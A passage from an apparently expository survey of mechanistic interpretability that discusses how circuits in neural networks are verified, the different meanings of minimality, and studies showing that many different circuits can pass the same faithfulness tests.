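The verified circuits were always robust, and only slightly larger than those from the sampled search, which took under a second. Size is the number of neurons for MNIST and the number of convolutional filters (groups of neurons that share weights) for the rest. The networks are image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions, not transformers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images.

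Minimality is harder to guarantee, partly because the word has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate these meanings with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the components are 1. The first component equals x₂, the next two equal x₁, the next two are 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and the last is always 0. Each pair cancels, so the network outputs x₂.

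| Faithful circuit | Kind of minimality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Components 1 to 5 | Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it |
| Components 1, 2 and 3 | Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| Components 2 and 4 | Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it |
| Component 1 | Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit is faithful |

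Removing components one at a time can get stuck at 1, 2 and 3, because 2 and 3 can only be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of such a search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. The example violates this condition because component 1 works alone but not with component 2. The condition holds if the search certifies both input and patching robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs counts as a possible patch. The certified patches then include any values an added component could produce.

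To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for groups of components whose corruption breaks the behaviour. In the four-node graph with two equal routes, corrupting both messages to t changes the answer, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one of the two. The smallest set with a member from every such group can't be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. If that set is faithful, no faithful circuit is smaller. They searched groups of up to three components, and in some runs this proved that a circuit was as small as possible.

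Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit in a feed-forward network is NP-hard even for one input. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every network. Finding the smallest circuit that works on all inputs is harder still, because just checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every input. Several kinds of approximate answer are also intractable. For this reason, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) leaves minimality out of its definition of a circuit.

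Quasi-minimal circuits, however, are easy to find. Binary search over a list of the edges can find a point where the edges up to there are sufficient but dropping the last one breaks the circuit. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests, compared with one per edge for ACDC. The guarantee is weak, since it shows only that one of the circuit's edges is necessary. The hardness results concern the worst case, and training can make a network much easier to analyse. For example, He and colleagues found their ten-edge circuit just by ranking weights by size.

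Statistical guarantees already exist for GPT-2 small. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for the average result of interventions drawn from a stated distribution. These intervals remain valid however often a researcher checks the results before stopping. On two-name circuits, they show that some apparent differences between methods are not statistically supported.

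Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples. They run any search method on many random subsamples of the data, keep the components it selects in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude those it leaves out equally often. For the rest they make no decision. If each subsample drops every example with probability p, the decisions stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

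r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. The shares are estimated from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with a confidence level chosen in advance. With EAP-IG as the search method, the certified circuits in GPT-2 small had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones at the same or higher accuracy. The certificate covers only stability, so a search that ignored the examples and always returned the same useless edges would pass.

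## Whether a verified circuit is the only one

Even a circuit with a certificate of stability may not be the only one that would pass the same tests. Many papers nevertheless reason as follows:

1. This circuit passes the tests.
2. Only one explanation can pass them.
3. Therefore this circuit is the mechanism.

Papers usually leave the second premise unstated. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, knew of no paper on circuits that states it as an assumption, but they collected phrases that assume it, such as "discover the circuit". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would identify a single explanation. The papers commonly offered scores such as faithfulness instead.

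If the second premise holds, the explanation is identifiable, meaning that only one explanation satisfies the tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that this depends on the network, the interventions we try, the kinds of explanation we allow and how we measure error. Removing interventions from the tests can enlarge the set of perfectly fitting explanations but cannot shrink it.

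Two explanations can differ in wiring, meaning which parts of the network they include, or in algorithm, meaning what they claim those parts compute. In the four-node graph with two equal routes, the circuit with only a's message to t and the one with only b's differ in wiring, but both are parts of Bellman-Ford. A network that works forwards from s and one that works backwards from t run different algorithms. The clock and the pizza are also different algorithms, though their wiring is the same at the level of whole blocks. He and colleagues' shortest-path circuits used different neurons for the same computation after each random initialisation.

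### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tested the second premise on networks small enough that they could list the candidate circuits. They trained feed-forward networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate. Starting from the algorithm, they took two formulas for XOR, tried to match their intermediate gates to groups of neurons, and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

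| Kind of explanation | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Ways to read one circuit as logic gates | 535.8 on average |
| Ways to locate one of the two formulas in the network | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect matches, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. The 85 circuits differ in wiring, but the test doesn't exclude circuits that only add an unneeded connection to another working circuit, so 85 probably overstates the number of competing mechanisms.

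The same circuit can be interpreted as implementing different algorithms. A simpler, hand-built XOR network shows how this happens. It has two hidden neurons, and its output is the first neuron's activation minus twice the second's.

| Inputs | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron is active when at least one input is 1 (OR), and the second when both are (AND). We can read the last step as "OR and not AND" or as "OR differs from AND". These readings disagree only when OR is 0 and AND is 1. No input produces that combination, but an interchange intervention can. If we take the first neuron's value from the input 0, 0 and the second's from 1, 1, the output is −2. That is closer to 0 than to 1, so only "OR and not AND" fits. Méloux and colleagues list readings of this kind for another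 XOR network, where one neuron, with the same threshold, counts as both an OR gate and a copy of its first input.

Interventions don't always single out one match, since all 159 passed them. But XOR is an easy test because its four inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source, and the answer is always 0 or 1. A wrong match would be less likely to pass in a network that outputs distances.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from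 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Rerunning the search

Nobody can list every candidate circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and see whether it returns the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as using a sample of prompts to estimate each edge's average patching effect over all prompts of the relevant kind.

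When each edge in GPT-2 small was patched on individual prompts from the two-name task, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averages over a limited sample of prompts can therefore rank edges in the wrong order, and because a cut-off decides which edges are included, small errors can produce different circuits.

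They then created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, and reran EAP-IG on each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the edges found in either. The overlap was 79% with newly generated prompts and 80% with paraphrased ones. Changing EAP-IG's settings could have a larger effect. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, two versions that combined scores differently and used different replacement values shared only 9% of their edges on the later-year task.

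These results are better evidence about the search than about the second premise, because many of the circuits fail the first premise. The circuits from resampled datasets disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average. The Llama model's circuits for the two-name task had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model at least 69% of the time. Two bad circuits can differ even if only one good circuit exists. The study therefore shows that the search returns unstable wiring, but it doesn't examine algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also note that they gave every edge equal weight, so their measure could miss a stable core.

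### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Makou and colleagues looked for such a core in a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and must then predict the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands and added a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they used ACDC to extract three circuits from each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

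The circuits seemed specialised by frequency. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, though by only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Even within a band, two circuits from the largest model shared only 38.5% of the edges found in either.

Functional tests didn't support specialisation. When Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one condition to those found in all five, accuracy on the other bands improved by 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the models above 70 million parameters, while those found in all five recovered just 14% in the largest model. We would expect this if ACDC selected among interchangeable routes and rarely selected the same one every time.

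Source-level evaluation hides this pattern because it restores the edges that differ between the circuits. The strict core's accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under source-level than under edge-level evaluation in the smallest model, and 85 points higher in the largest.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their method detects two mechanisms when a network has two. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue at the start of each prompt showing which rule applied. One rule required the network to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, and the other required it to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, switching off the attention heads in the last three layers harmed only the copying, while switching off the feed-forward blocks there harmed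 only the lookup. The method found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, circuits for different rules shared 21%, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

This control is an easy case because the two rules rely on different kinds of component, so it doesn't show that the method would detect subtler differences in a pretrained model. A circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the transfer test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions or between parts of a component, so the study could have missed specialisation at a finer level.

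Circuits had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own bands. Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling, because it disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near chance, which left little room for any advantage. Under mean ablation, the advantage was about 7 points in two of the models, though it wasn't statistically significant.

In the models above 70 million parameters, swapping activations between prompts from different bands gave an IIA of at least 94%, almost the same as swapping within a band. These swaps worked best in late layers, where the last token may already hold the answer, so two different algorithms could also pass the test. The best-supported conclusion is that the wiring differs but the algorithm is probably the same. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Makou and colleagues don't claim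 that the models contain several independent routes, since an unstable search or a test that many overlapping circuits pass could also explain the differences.

### Circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that there may be no essential core. They learned a mask over GPT-2's edges for the two-name task, then a second mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Each one scores the right name above the wrong one on every prompt when all other edges are set to zero. Over 20 runs, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

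They also prove that such circuits exist under certain assumptions. If each edge contributes roughly separately to the output, a circuit's output is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with network size that different sets of edges must produce nearly the same sum, just as 1 + 4 equals 2 + 3. The proof shows that the circuits use different edges, but not that they run different algorithms.

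The experiments give weaker support to the idea that the network has many independent mechanisms. The 11 shared edges alone still produced the right name over 90% of the time, which suggests that the circuits have a common core. Three of these edges, which form a path through a single attention head, produced it 86.7% of the time, and Chen and colleagues couldn't find a good circuit for the whole task without them. They found good circuits without them only after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. But with the order fixed, the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by copying whichever name is there.

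The head on that path is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to work against the right answer in the intact model. When the inputs that steer its attention are replaced with zeros, it presumably attends to all earlier tokens equally and lowers the repeated name's score more than any other name's. This would leave the right name ahead, but by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

Removing either of the two large circuits leaves the model with about 46% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing, even though over 90% of the other circuit's edges remain. Either the 96 edges they share are essential, or each circuit works only when most of the network is switched off. Neither possibility fits the claim that both circuits independently support the task in the intact model.

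How closely a circuit must match the full model also affects how many circuits pass. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a loss based only on the task, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their edges, compared with 34% when the loss was the KL divergence from the full model's output.

A model that is close to changing its answer may also have more alternative circuits. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Patching 12 neurons with their values from a question about the main character often changed the answer, for example from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

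In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. The results show which neurons are enough to change an answer, but they don't show that the subsets run different algorithms.

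### Whether uniqueness matters

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict a network's behaviour and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. If two circuits are equally useful, researchers may not need to choose between them.

A circuit's usefulness can depend on knowing the alternatives, though. In the graph with two equal routes, a's message alone predicts the right distance to t, but someone who wants to control the network has to know about b's message too. The prediction also fails if s–a becomes longer, because the circuit with only a's message then gives a longer distance while the full network still answers 5.

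Another response is to make the tests stricter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the allowed explanations when they are too flexible. Non-linear alignment maps are an example, since Sutter and colleagues could use them to align algorithms even with randomly initialised networks. When the network has redundant routes, as in the XOR example, the paper recommends using more kinds of intervention. The argument for doing so is strongest for those who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm, because evidence that fits two algorithms can't show which one it runs.

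Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't guarantee a unique one. In the graph with two equal routes, the circuit with only a's message and the circuit with only b's message are equally small, and Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their networks either. But both of these circuits fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, and the circuit with both messages passes. Some of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from looking for the smallest sufficient part of a mechanism instead of the whole mechanism.

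Several circuits may also describe one mechanism at different levels. Makou and colleagues' circuits differ in their edges, but the edges they share involve most of the heads known to copy repeated sequences. Li and Subramani likewise found that circuits were stable across inputs when the units were whole components but varied when the units were neurons. A coarse description can be correct without specifying which edges carry the information.

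The coarse description also makes fewer predictions. "Add up the weights along each path and keep the smallest total" describes both the forward and the backward procedure on the original four-node graph. But if we set the number stored at a to 1, the forward procedure returns 4 and the backward one returns 3, and we can't predict from the coarse description which answer the network will give.
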